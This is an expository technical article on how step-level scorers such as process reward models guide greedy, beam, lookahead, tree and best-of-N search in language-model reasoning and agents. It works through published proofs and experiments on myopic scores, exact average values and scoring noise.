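# Choosing the best next step: how step-level verification affects long trajectories

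## Step scorers, search methods and what "myopic" means

Many AI systems work through a task in steps. A language model solving a mathematics problem writes its reasoning line by line. A web agent, which is a model that operates a browser, clicks, reads the new page and clicks again. A simulator computes the state of its world one moment at a time. The full sequence of steps is a trajectory, and the part produced so far is a prefix. At any prefix, the system can propose several candidates for the next step. A second component, the step scorer, then rates the candidates, and the system continues from the one rated highest.

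This rule is appealing because it can stop mistakes early. If the scorer rejects a false line in a proof at once, only that step is wasted rather than the whole trajectory. But a step can look good or bad for reasons that have little to do with how the task turns out. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that has to post a comment, but must first leave the page for the login form and then come back. A scorer that rates closeness to the comment box marks down the step of leaving, even though every successful trajectory goes through the login form. Estimating the chance of eventually posting the comment instead would lead the scorer to mark that step up.

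### Where learned step scorers came from

At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained two kinds of scorer on grade-school word problems. They trained one on whether the final answer was right, and the other, the process reward model (PRM), on the judgements of people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At OpenAI, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled this up to 800,000 human step labels on harder competition problems. Its PRM solved 78% of a test set when used to choose among complete solutions. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates them automatically. A model writes eight completions from each step, and the step is labelled according to whether they reach the known answer. According to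 *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more recent scorers also learn from the verdicts of stronger models, or write out a rationale before judging. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in code, robotics and agents as well as mathematics.

The move from human labels to completions saved money. It also changed what the number means.

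### What a step score can estimate

Human labels in the style of Lightman and colleagues record whether a step is correct, meaning true and reasonable given what precedes it. Their own data collection showed that correct steps can make little or no progress towards a solution. In an early phase, labellers rated several alternatives at each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one (correct, but no advance) if none was positive. Trajectories often got stuck in long runs of sensible neutral steps that approached a solution slowly or never reached one.

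A label from completions instead records the chance of success if a given model continues from the current step. In reinforcement learning, this is called a value. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish correctness, which concerns the steps already taken, from value, which concerns an answer not yet reached. The two coincide once the answer is written. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, make the same distinction and criticize the field for blurring it by training models on estimates of future success and then using them to judge present correctness.

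Completions give two kinds of label. The soft estimate is the share that reach the right answer, and the hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats both as standard. The two can differ a lot. For example, if the model succeeds from a step 20% of the time, the soft label is about 0.2, but with eight completions the hard label has an 83% chance of being 1.

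The hard estimate crudely approximates a third quantity, the best achievable result. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the value of a prefix as 1 if any continuation ends in a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A prefix with value 1 is viable. For tasks with graded results, *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) defines the value as the highest final score among all endings reachable from the prefix. The paper notes that computing this means searching a potentially enormous space of endings.

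Lastly, a score can measure progress (called advantage in reinforcement learning), which is the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for it with a small example. A search holds two prefixes. A candidate step from one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a candidate step from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by the absolute chance of success can still keep the first step and drop the second, because the first started from a stronger position. They propose adding progress to the score so that the search explores prefixes that are improving. When all the candidates extend the same prefix, though, subtracting the earlier chance lowers every score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

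Progress also depends on which model continues the solution. Most steps register as no progress if that model is so weak that it nearly always fails, or so strong that it nearly always succeeds, wherever it continues from. For example, a step that only restates the question does not change a strong model's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate "prover" model, chosen so that its success rate differs between good and bad steps.

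### Five ways to use the score

Take a problem that needs ten steps, and a budget of 16 candidates at a time.

Greedy step selection samples 16 candidates for the next step, keeps only the one with the highest score, and repeats. Over 10 steps, this generates 16 × 10 = 160 candidates. Uesato and colleagues used this procedure to produce training data, with 96 candidates per step and at most 15 steps. They preferred to answer test questions by choosing among whole solutions, because choosing after every step had raised the final-answer error by 1–2% in early experiments.

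Beam search keeps several prefixes after each step. If it keeps only one, it is the same as greedy selection. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the system samples 16 first steps, keeps the top four, and samples four continuations of each, which gives 16 candidates for the next round. The total is again 160 steps.

Lookahead search scores a candidate step by generating up to *k* further steps and applying the scorer to the end of that simulation. It then discards the simulated steps and keeps only the score. Beam search is the same procedure with *k* = 0. Lookahead search generates up to *k* + 1 steps per candidate, so with *k* = 3 the total rises to as many as 640 steps.

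Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree in rounds. Each round selects a promising prefix in the tree, adds some candidate steps below it, runs the model from one of them to the end of the task, and passes the final score back to every earlier step on the path. Here, sixteen rounds with eight new candidates each generate at most 16 × (8 + 9) = 272 steps. An agent that rebuilds the tree after every real action generates a similar number each time. Snell and colleagues regard their lookahead search as MCTS without the random exploration.

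In best-of-N, the system writes 16 complete trajectories independently, 160 steps in total, and only then picks the one with the highest score. If the scorer rates single steps, the system has to combine the ratings into one score per trajectory. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues use the score of the last step.

At this budget, greedy selection, beam search and best-of-16 generate the same number of steps, but they differ in how much of the trajectory exists when a choice is made.

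### One choice, worked through

Suppose a model is solving an equation and has two candidate steps. Step A multiplies out all the brackets. It is clearly valid, so a correctness scorer gives it 0.9, but it leaves a messy expression from which the model reaches the right answer only 20% of the time. Step B makes a substitution that is less clearly valid, so the scorer gives it 0.6, but from there the model reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that the scorer can identify a correct solution once it is complete.

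| Method | With correctness scores | With success scores |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | B |
| Beam search, two prefixes kept | Keeps both; A starts ahead | Keeps both; B starts ahead |
| Lookahead, a few steps | Probably A, unless the trouble shows by then | B |
| Lookahead, one sampled run to the end | B about 75% of the time | B about 75% of the time |
| MCTS with many runs | B | B |
| Best-of-N | No choice here; a correct complete solution wins | The same |

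Beam search gives B more steps to catch up. If the search ranks prefixes by the product of their step scores, B's later steps must make up a factor of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6) before A's descendants fill the beam.

The 75% for a full lookahead comes from comparing one run from each step. B's run succeeds and A's fails 56% of the time, the reverse happens 6% of the time, and the other 38% are ties, which a coin toss splits evenly. This is a large gain for a correctness scorer, but a loss for a scorer that already had the exact success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, because one random run from each step replaces them. MCTS reduces this randomness by averaging many runs, which takes more compute.

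The success of best-of-N depends on how often the model proposes each step. If it proposes A and B equally often, a trajectory succeeds 45% of the time. At least one of two trajectories is correct 70% of the time, which matches the success rate of committing to B and continuing unaided. With eight trajectories, at least one is correct 99% of the time. The correctness scorer does no harm here because the trajectories it scores already include the mistakes that A led to.

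### When the locally best step is the right one

Greedy selection has a bad name that it only partly deserves. Write V(*s*) for the best result reachable from prefix *s*. Some next step must lie on the way to that result, so

V(*s*) = the largest V(*s* + *a*) over all possible next steps *a*.

A system that always takes the step with the largest V never lowers the best result it can still reach. When the trajectory ends, V is the result obtained, so the system has achieved the best result that was available at the start, without looking ahead or keeping a second prefix. Cinquin and colleagues state that greedy search with a PRM is optimal if the score ranks steps by their true value and the system can list every possible step.

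The benefit can be large. Suppose that at each of ten steps, half of the model's candidates keep the prefix viable and half ruin it for good. A complete trajectory then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, and best-of-16 solves the problem less than 2% of the time. Greedy selection with a faithful score generates the same 160 steps but needs only one viable candidate among 16 at each step, so it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

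No language model can list every possible step, so in practice the condition also requires a good step to be among the candidates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) distinguishes two ways greedy search can leave a viable prefix. Either the generator proposed no viable step, or it proposed one and the scorer preferred a step that was not viable. Only the second is a selection error. If the candidates are adequate, choosing locally therefore does harm only when the score ranks them differently from their best achievable results.

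Steps A and B are both viable, since the model sometimes succeeds from either, so a ranking by best achievable result ties them. A is worse only because the model that continues from it is fallible. For a system that will make its later choices imperfectly, the chance of success under its actual way of continuing is a more useful guide. In an all-or-nothing task with predictable steps, greedy selection using the exact value of that chance is also safe, because any step with a chance above zero is viable, and so the step with the highest chance is viable whenever any candidate is. The same is not true of graded tasks, where a step with a good average result can rank above one with a poor average but a much better best case.

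A score can depart from the right ranking in two ways, the first of which is measuring the wrong thing. A myopic score rates the present step without accounting for what it leads to, as the correctness scores of A and B do. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "myopic trap" for an action that has the best step score but a poor long-run outcome, and proves that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Even a flawless judge of correctness is myopic in this sense. Myopia is also separate from greediness, which is a property of the selection rule, so beam search on a myopic score is still myopic, while greedy selection on a true value is not. A myopic score does no damage on a routine problem where any valid step leads to the answer.

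The other departure is error, where the scorer estimates the right quantity inaccurately, as when a success scorer rates A at 0.55 and B at 0.50. Only errors that change the order of the candidates affect the choice. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) find in *Know What You Don't Know* that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, but best-of-N and beam search use only the ranking, so overestimates that preserve the order don't affect them. Uneven errors can change the order, and Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM they tested approximates values poorly. How much harm one wrong choice does depends on the task. A chain of reasoning that never backtracks can't recover from a step that rules out a correct answer, whereas a web agent that clicks the wrong link can often go back.

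Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces error but doesn't correct a wrong target. Whether a given fault is an error or a wrong target depends on what the score is for. Zhang and colleagues object to labels from completions because a model can reach the right answer from an incorrect step, or a wrong answer from a correct one. If the goal is to find the first false line in a proof, such labels are often wrong. But if the goal is to choose which step to continue from, a false line that the model reliably recovers from should score high, because it is likely to lead to the right answer.

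## Proofs that a locally best step can ruin a trajectory

A step scorer can ruin a trajectory even when its estimates are exact, if the quantity it estimates doesn't determine how the task ends. Two sets of proofs isolate this cause. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues study scores that may be unrelated to what happens later. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a score that exactly predicts the average future outcome, when the search depends on the best one.

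### A trap with two actions

Wang and colleagues consider an agent in a deterministic world, where each action leads to one known next state and earns a reward. The agent's total reward measures its success, but it chooses actions using a separate step score. In Proposition 3.1, they prove that for any score that rates one action above another in some state, there is a task containing that state where greedily choosing the highest-scoring action earns a total of zero, while another choice earns an arbitrarily large amount.

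The task needs only two steps. Suppose the score gives action *a* 0.8 and action *b* 0.3:

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the first step | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the second step | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 10 |

Greedy selection takes *a* and ends with 0. Raising the later reward from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change the choice, because the score doesn't depend on that reward. The loss therefore has no upper limit. If the task only has right and wrong answers, the loss is at most one right answer, but the agent is still certain to fail a task it could have solved.

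Both actions earn the same first-step reward, so even a perfect report of the immediate reward would not distinguish them. The preference for *a* comes from something else, such as how plausible the action looks. The web agent that has to log in before commenting faces a similar choice, but it can usually go back. In the construction, it is impossible to go back because the only action available after *a* ends the task with no reward.

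### Why a wider beam can fail too

Proposition 3.2 extends the trap to beam search that ranks prefixes by the sum of their step scores. Suppose the beam keeps four prefixes, and the first step offers five decoys that score 1 each and one good action that scores 0. The decoys fill the beam, and the search discards the only path to a reward before it finds any reward. A beam that keeps 100 prefixes fails in the same way when there are 101 decoys.

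The proof fixes the beam width before building the task. In the task with five decoys, a beam of six would keep every action, but it would still fail if it chose among the finished trajectories by the same sum, because each decoy finishes with a total of 1 and the good path with 0. The extra width helps only if the system has a better way to judge complete trajectories, such as running a program's tests.

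For beam search to discard the best path at the first step, there must also be enough higher-scoring actions to fill the beam. If every state offers two actions, there are only four prefixes after two steps, so a beam of four cannot discard any until the third step. A wider beam therefore delays the first discard, which helps if the scores become more informative as the trajectory grows.

### One step of lookahead, and rewards that come later

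Proposition 3.3 uses the two-action task again. A lookahead policy simulates each action and the step after it, adds up the rewards, and gets 0 for *a* and 10 for *b*, so it picks *b*, which gives the best possible result.

Unlike greedy selection, this policy looks one step further ahead and uses the true rewards instead of the step score. It needs the true rewards because every score after the first step in the decoy task is zero, so a lookahead search that simulated the next step and then applied the step score there would find only ties. The policy also needs an accurate simulator, which Wang and colleagues assume.

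The paper describes the result as a failure of every policy that relies only on step scores, but the proof covers only policies whose scorer rates *a* higher. A greedy policy whose scorer rated *b* higher would earn the full 10. The case for lookahead is stronger when the scorer has no information about which action leads to the reward. For example, a second task could look identical at the first step but give the reward of 10 after *a*. Any fixed scorer that uses only what is visible at that step would then be wrong in one of the two tasks. If the tasks are equally common, a greedy policy using that scorer earns 5 on average, while the lookahead policy earns 10.

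Lookahead has its own version of the trap. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider a policy that adds up the next *k* rewards, including the candidate action's own, and treats everything later as zero. For a task of *H* steps in which no single reward exceeds *R*, they construct a case where the policy loses at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *H* = 21, *k* = 3 and *R* = 1, the task contains five segments of four steps each. At the start of a segment the agent picks a good action or a decoy. The good one pays 1 at the fourth step and the decoy pays nothing, but the policy sees three zeros either way. The step score breaks the tie in favour of the decoy, so the policy earns 0 out of a possible 5.

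Breaking these ties at random would give the correct action half the time. However, a small early reward for the decoy would break the tie in favor of the wrong action. Increasing *k* to 4 solves this task, but not a similar one whose rewards arrive one step later. (The appendix counts the lookahead needed for the two-action task as *k* = 2, while Proposition 3.3 counts it as *k* = 1.) Game programmers call this problem the horizon effect, a name Hans Berliner gave it in 1973. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead can't detect a loss that lies just beyond them.

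Simulating to the end gives a stronger guarantee. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) studies a method called rollout, which tries each candidate next word, completes the sequence by greedy selection, and keeps the word whose completed sequence is most probable. The paper proves that the result is at least as probable as the plain greedy sequence. This guarantee does not hold if the simulation stops early, and searching more steps ahead can worsen the result, though the paper describes the known examples of this as artificial and apparently rare in practice. The formula above also describes a worst case, and it is most relevant to tasks where the decisive reward comes late.

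### How far these proofs reach

Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score estimates future return. Their propositions therefore rule out a general guarantee for step scores, but they don't apply to a scorer that estimates value well. In the two-action task, the exact values are 0 for *a* and 10 for *b*, so greedy selection on these values succeeds.

An accurate step-level score can make an otherwise impractical search easy. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a generator that writes random strings of *D* zeros and ones, where only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing whole strings until one is acceptable takes 2^*D* × *D* calls to the generator on average. If a perfect verifier checks after each symbol whether an acceptable ending is still possible, the average falls to 2*D*. For *D* = 20, that is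 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

Wang and colleagues also conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning can't amount to planning. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but their token scores need not be myopic. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove that for any reward on complete sequences, there are next-token scores that reproduce exactly the distribution in which a sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Each score equals the immediate reward plus a "soft value" of what follows, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores at the following step.

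In the two-action task, working backwards from the end scores *a* at 0 and *b* at 10. A model that samples actions from these scores picks *b* 99.995% of the time, even though it still chooses one action at a time. The theorem proves that such scores exist, but not that training finds them. Computing them exactly requires working backwards through every possible sequence. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning during training, but object that the trained model can't revise its early choices when it runs.

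The propositions do not show how often real tasks contain such traps. Answering that requires experiments, such as those Wang and colleagues ran on knowledge graphs.

### When an exact average is the wrong target

Whether a scorer with the exact value of every prefix would solve the problem depends on what happens after the choice. Suppose a system is speeding up a program, and its result is graded from 0 to 100. If it tunes the existing loop, every completion scores 60. If it switches to a different algorithm, 90% of completions score 40 and 10% score 100. The switch averages 46, so a scorer that uses exact averages would rate tuning higher.

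That is the right choice for a system that will write a single completion. A system that writes four or more completions and keeps the fastest program should switch. With 16 completions, switching lets it find the excellent version 81% of the time and score 89 on average. The average value is accurate in every case, but it describes a system that keeps its first completion.

The average is nevertheless the usual target because it is easy to estimate by sampling completions. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), for example, trains a scorer to predict the expected reward when a reference model finishes the response, then uses beam search to keep the candidates with the highest predictions.

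Rohatgi and colleagues show that this combination can fail badly even when the predictions are exact. If the score of a prefix is the best reward reachable from it, beam search finds the best trajectory at any width. Their Example C.1 instead scores a prefix by the average reward of its possible completions. The generator writes random strings of zeros and ones, which can have any even length. At length 20, a string that starts with 1 always earns 1/512, while a string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten symbols are all 0 and nothing otherwise.

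| First symbol | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,024 (about 0.001) | 1 |
| 1 | 1/512 (about 0.002) | 1/512 (about 0.002) |

These averages stay the same for the first ten symbols because the middle of the string doesn't affect them. By the tenth symbol, there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, and all of them outrank every prefix that starts with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore discards every path to the reward of 1 and ends with about 0.002. The width needed to avoid this doubles with every two symbols added to the string.

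The same exact values work much better if the system samples each symbol with a probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the value. It then starts with 0 a third of the time. In the second half of the string, any wrong symbol has a value of zero, so every run that starts with 0 earns the reward of 1. The average reward is about 0.33, roughly 170 times what beam search gets. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than this kind of sampling on some other tasks.

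Greedy selection, which picks the action with the best exact average outcome under a base policy, is never worse on average than following that policy. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as a basic result of control theory. Example C.1 is consistent with it, since the unaided generator averages 0.0015 and greedy selection gets 0.0020. But the result only guarantees that greedy selection does at least as well as the generator, and both values are far below 1.

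### Scores between the average and the best

One response is to give excellent endings more weight. Example C.2 tests this with a soft value, a score with an adjustable parameter β. To compute it, divide each reward by β, average the exponentials of the results, take the logarithm, and multiply by β. A large β gives nearly the plain average reward, while a β close to zero gives nearly the best reward.

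The task is the same, except that a string starting with 1 now earns 0.5. With 20 symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues' formula sets β at about 0.08. The soft value of starting with 0 is 0.44, far above the plain average of 0.001 but still below the 0.50 for starting with 1. Beam search therefore makes the same mistake and ends with 0.5, although the best string starting with 0 earns 1. Sampling from the distribution that matches the soft value earns about 0.67 on average.

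In this instance, a β below about 0.072 would reverse the order. But that threshold is inversely proportional to the length of the string, so longer trajectories need a score closer to the pure maximum. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on image and molecule generators among others, argues that choosing the candidate with the highest soft value only looks greedy, because a perfect soft value already accounts for later steps. Example C.2 adds that even a perfect soft value can fail to find the best trajectory if β is too large.

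Scores close to the best ending's reward are also hard to learn from samples. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* writes the hard label as a maximum over sampled completions, so the label reflects the best ending only if a sample reaches it. After a first symbol of 0 in these examples, only one completion in 1,024 reaches the reward of 1. Eight sampled completions would include it less than 1% of the time, and an even chance of including it requires about 710. A sampled maximum is therefore least reliable when the best ending is rare, which is also when the best ending's reward differs most from the average.

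Both of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples depend on graded rewards. With right-or-wrong answers, greedy selection on the exact chance of success avoids ruined prefixes, but it can still choose the harder of two viable ones. Suppose one prefix leaves a single difficult step, which the model gets right 2% of the time. Another leaves the ten coin-toss steps of the earlier example. The model alone succeeds from there about 0.1% of the time, but greedy selection among 16 candidates per step almost never fails if the scorer recognizes the viable ones. The same search succeeds from the first prefix only 28% of the time. The exact chance still favours the first prefix because it measures how often the model succeeds alone, without selection at each step.

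Setlur and colleagues tried a measure between the two extremes when they scored progress on mathematics problems. Their "prover" could be a best-of-*K* version of the model, which succeeds if any of *K* completions does. If one completion succeeds with probability *p*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. They found that moderate values of *K* above 1 improved the model more than *K* = 1 did. Using a larger *K* changes how much progress a step from one prefix appears to make compared with a step from another. When answers are either right or wrong, it does not reorder steps from the same prefix, because a higher *p* always gives the prover a higher probability of success.

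Judging a prefix by its best possible continuation can also fail, if the generator never writes that continuation. In a second construction by Botta and colleagues, the task is to write a string with an even number of ones. The generator writes all but the last symbol at random, then adds the symbol that makes the number of ones odd, unless the string so far matches one hidden string. A check of whether an even number is still possible approves every unfinished prefix, since one more symbol can always fix the count. The check therefore gives no guidance, and the number of calls needed to find the hidden string grows exponentially with its length. The generator's exact average success is above zero only for prefixes of the hidden string, so greedy selection on that average would lead straight to it.

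## How scoring errors grow with search width and trajectory length

In the proofs above, the harm came from what the score measured. Even a score meant to measure the right quantity, such as the chance of eventual success, is only an estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats this chance as a hidden variable that a scorer must learn from a limited number of sampled completions. The resulting noise can be large. If a search runs eight completions from each of two steps whose true chances of success are 70% and 50%, the observed success rate for each step has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the 20-point difference between the steps.

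Scoring errors like this can do more damage when a search compares more candidates or the trajectory is longer. The two effects have different causes, so we start with a single choice.

### The highest of many noisy scores

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) models one round of beam search with *n* candidates. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise, with the same standard deviation σ for all candidates. One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the other *n* − 1 by Δ.

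Noise is as likely to lower a wrong candidate's score as to raise it. But to come first, the correct candidate has to beat the luckiest of the wrong ones, and with more wrong candidates the luckiest is luckier. The highest of *n* − 1 noise terms averages about

σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With 15 wrong candidates, this is 2.3σ. The correct candidate gets no such bonus because there is only one of it. Once the bonus exceeds Δ, the best wrong score is higher on average than the correct one. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

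*n* = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

which Dalal and colleagues present as the largest useful pool of candidates. In their version of beam search, each of *k* prefixes gets *k* continuations, so the pool is *k*² and the largest useful beam width is the square root of *n*, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Beam width | Chance that the top score among 16 is the correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
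| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 87% |

The pool grows very quickly as the scorer improves. In the example with eight completions, Δ/σ is about 1.2 and the formula gives a pool of 3. Running 32 completions from each step would halve the noise and raise the pool to about 17.

These numbers are rough because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. For example, the highest of 15 noise terms averages 1.7σ, but the formula gives 2.3σ. With exact averages, the three pool sizes in the table become about 4, 28 and 440.

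### Noise alone does not make selection worse than chance

The model in Dalal and colleagues' paper does not support their conclusion that, beyond this pool size, search can be expected to do worse than taking a single sample. When Δ/σ is 1, the formula gives a limit of fewer than three candidates. Yet with 16 candidates, the correct one scores highest 26% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 6% of the time.

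If Δ were zero, each of the 16 candidates would have a 1 in 16 chance of scoring highest. Any Δ above zero raises the correct candidate's chance, however much noise there is, even though the best of the 15 wrong candidates has a higher score on average.

Accuracy in the model falls from 76% with two candidates to 26% with 16. However, the model includes only one correct candidate in every pool, so the accuracy of a random pick also falls, from 50% to 6%. With a real generator that is right a quarter of the time, larger pools contain more correct candidates on average. With the same noise, the top-scoring candidate is then correct 45% of the time in a pool of four and 64% in a pool of 16, compared with 25% for a single sample.

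Beam search also tolerates more scoring error than the model implies, because it keeps several prefixes. A beam that keeps four of 16 candidates retains the single correct one 61% of the time when Δ/σ is 1. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that both simplifications are pessimistic, and describe their width as a lower bound on the safe width. This is more defensible than their other claim, that search can help only below this width.

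*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines the probability that a candidate is correct given its score. As long as this probability rises with the score, the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be correct than a random one. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if some candidates with high scores are less likely to be correct than candidates with lower scores.

Systematic bias can cause this, for example if a scorer overrates wrong steps that are fluently written, and so can uneven noise. Suppose half of all candidates are correct. Correct candidates score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scores 1 is correct 69% of the time, but one that scores 4 is correct only 14% of the time, because very high scores come mostly from the noisier group. Picking the higher of two scores is right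 59% of the time, but picking the highest of 16 is right 40% of the time, worse than the 50% from a single sample, even though correct candidates score higher on average.

### A test with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects spanning mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4, where width 1 means generating one sample without selection. They scored candidates with either perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts its own text and needs no extra training, or a PRM from the Math-Shepherd project.

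| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Whether the widest beam helped depended on the scorer. With the PRM, it gained 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. With perplexity, it gained nothing for Qwen and lost 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral.

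The losses are less certain than the gains. Llama's accuracy with perplexity has a standard error of 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 points at width 4, so the 5.4-point drop could partly be chance. If the drop is real, equal noise on every candidate cannot explain it, because a score unrelated to correctness would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, as happened with Qwen. Perplexity would have to favour wrong steps, which is plausible because it gives better scores to predictable text whether or not the text is true. Perplexity is therefore noisy and also measures the wrong thing, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two problems.

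It also doesn't test the formula directly, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that the largest useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. All three models did best with the PRM at width 4, so the experiment never reached a width at which a good scorer starts to fail. Wider searches would have taken a lot of compute, since one run of one subject at width 4 already took about a week on a single GPU.

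On high-school biology questions, Mistral scored 59.7% with perplexity-guided search at width 4, against 63.0% for single samples. Many of the search's choices were narrow, with the top two candidates scoring within 0.1 of each other in 44% of 2,770 selections. On one question, the search rejected a path to the correct answer because a path to a wrong one scored 0.009 higher.

Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins in a small trial before widening a search. Small margins are a useful warning, but they also occur when two candidates are equally good. Dalal and colleagues also recommend a trial that compares width 2 with width 1 on questions with known answers, which gives more direct evidence.

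They found 25 questions where the single sample was right and the wider search was wrong, and reported that the wider search consistently ended with a higher score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that maximises a score should usually end with a higher one, even on questions it gets right.

They also propose subtracting the expected bonus from the top score, but have not tested this. It would not change which candidate in a pool scores highest. It could only help in comparing that candidate with one from outside the pool, such as an unselected sample.

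### The same small error at every step

A scoring error too small to matter once can recur at every step of a long trajectory. Rohatgi and colleagues isolate this effect in Example 3.1. A generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The value of an acceptable prefix is the chance that the remaining letters also avoid *c*, which is 2/3 raised to the number of letters left. The scorer is exact except that it overrates acceptable prefixes ending in *a*, say by 10%.

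The system samples letters using the score-weighted probabilities introduced with Example C.1. With exact values, it would write *a* and *b* equally often. The flaw shifts the odds to 1.1:1 in favor of *a*, so the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

| Length of string | Expected number of *a*'s without the error | With the error | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.5 |
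| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 |

The shift is proportional to the length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. The error is hard to notice at 100 letters, but at 10,000 letters a string with equal numbers of *a* and *b* is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be.

Every string is still acceptable, though, because a prefix that contains *c* has a value of zero, and raising zero by 10% leaves it at zero. The errors distort the distribution of outputs, which matters to someone who wants a representative sample, such as a varied set of test cases for a program, but not to someone who needs one correct answer. Greedy selection would produce only *a*'s, which is also acceptable. More generally, in right-or-wrong tasks, an error that multiplies each value by a limited factor cannot make a prefix that can no longer succeed score higher than one that still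 can.

Real scorers rarely give ruined prefixes a score of exactly zero, so a limit on the absolute error may be more realistic, but it guarantees much less. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions, only one string of 20 zeros and ones is acceptable. The scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to ten symbols and is exact after that. None of its scores is wrong by more than 0.001, because even the right ten-symbol prefix has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading to the acceptable string. But the scores give no guidance for the first ten symbols, so the search has to guess them from 1,024 possibilities.

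### A score that arrives one step late

Example 3.2 uses a scorer with a different flaw. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. Rohatgi and colleagues want a distribution that favours ones while staying close to the generator, rather than a string of all ones. With exact scores, sampling produces ones 73% of the time.

The flawed scorer gives each prefix the correct score for that prefix without its latest symbol. Every score is within a factor of two of its correct value. But all candidates for the next symbol extend the same prefix, so they get identical scores, and the system writes ones only 50% of the time, the same rate as the generator alone. The average reward falls from 0.73 to 0.50 at any length.

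With this error, the score gives no guidance on the current choice but keeps all the information about earlier ones. One step of lookahead would fix it completely, because the score after one more symbol is the candidate's exact score. Keeping several prefixes would also help, because those that added a 1 pull ahead in the next round. Rohatgi and colleagues develop a third option, backtracking.

Training can cause delays of this kind. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task where the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn, while other positions reveal the most recent answer. A scorer trained on this task can end up informative only at the positions that reveal the answer, which come after the steps that determined it.

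### Errors that cancel out

Errors do not always accumulate with length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score in a trajectory of *H* steps is within a factor κ of the true value, the sampled distribution differs from the intended one by at most *H*√(2 log κ). This difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it cannot exceed 1. With errors of up to 10%, the bound passes 1 at three steps, so it guarantees nothing for trajectories of that length or longer.

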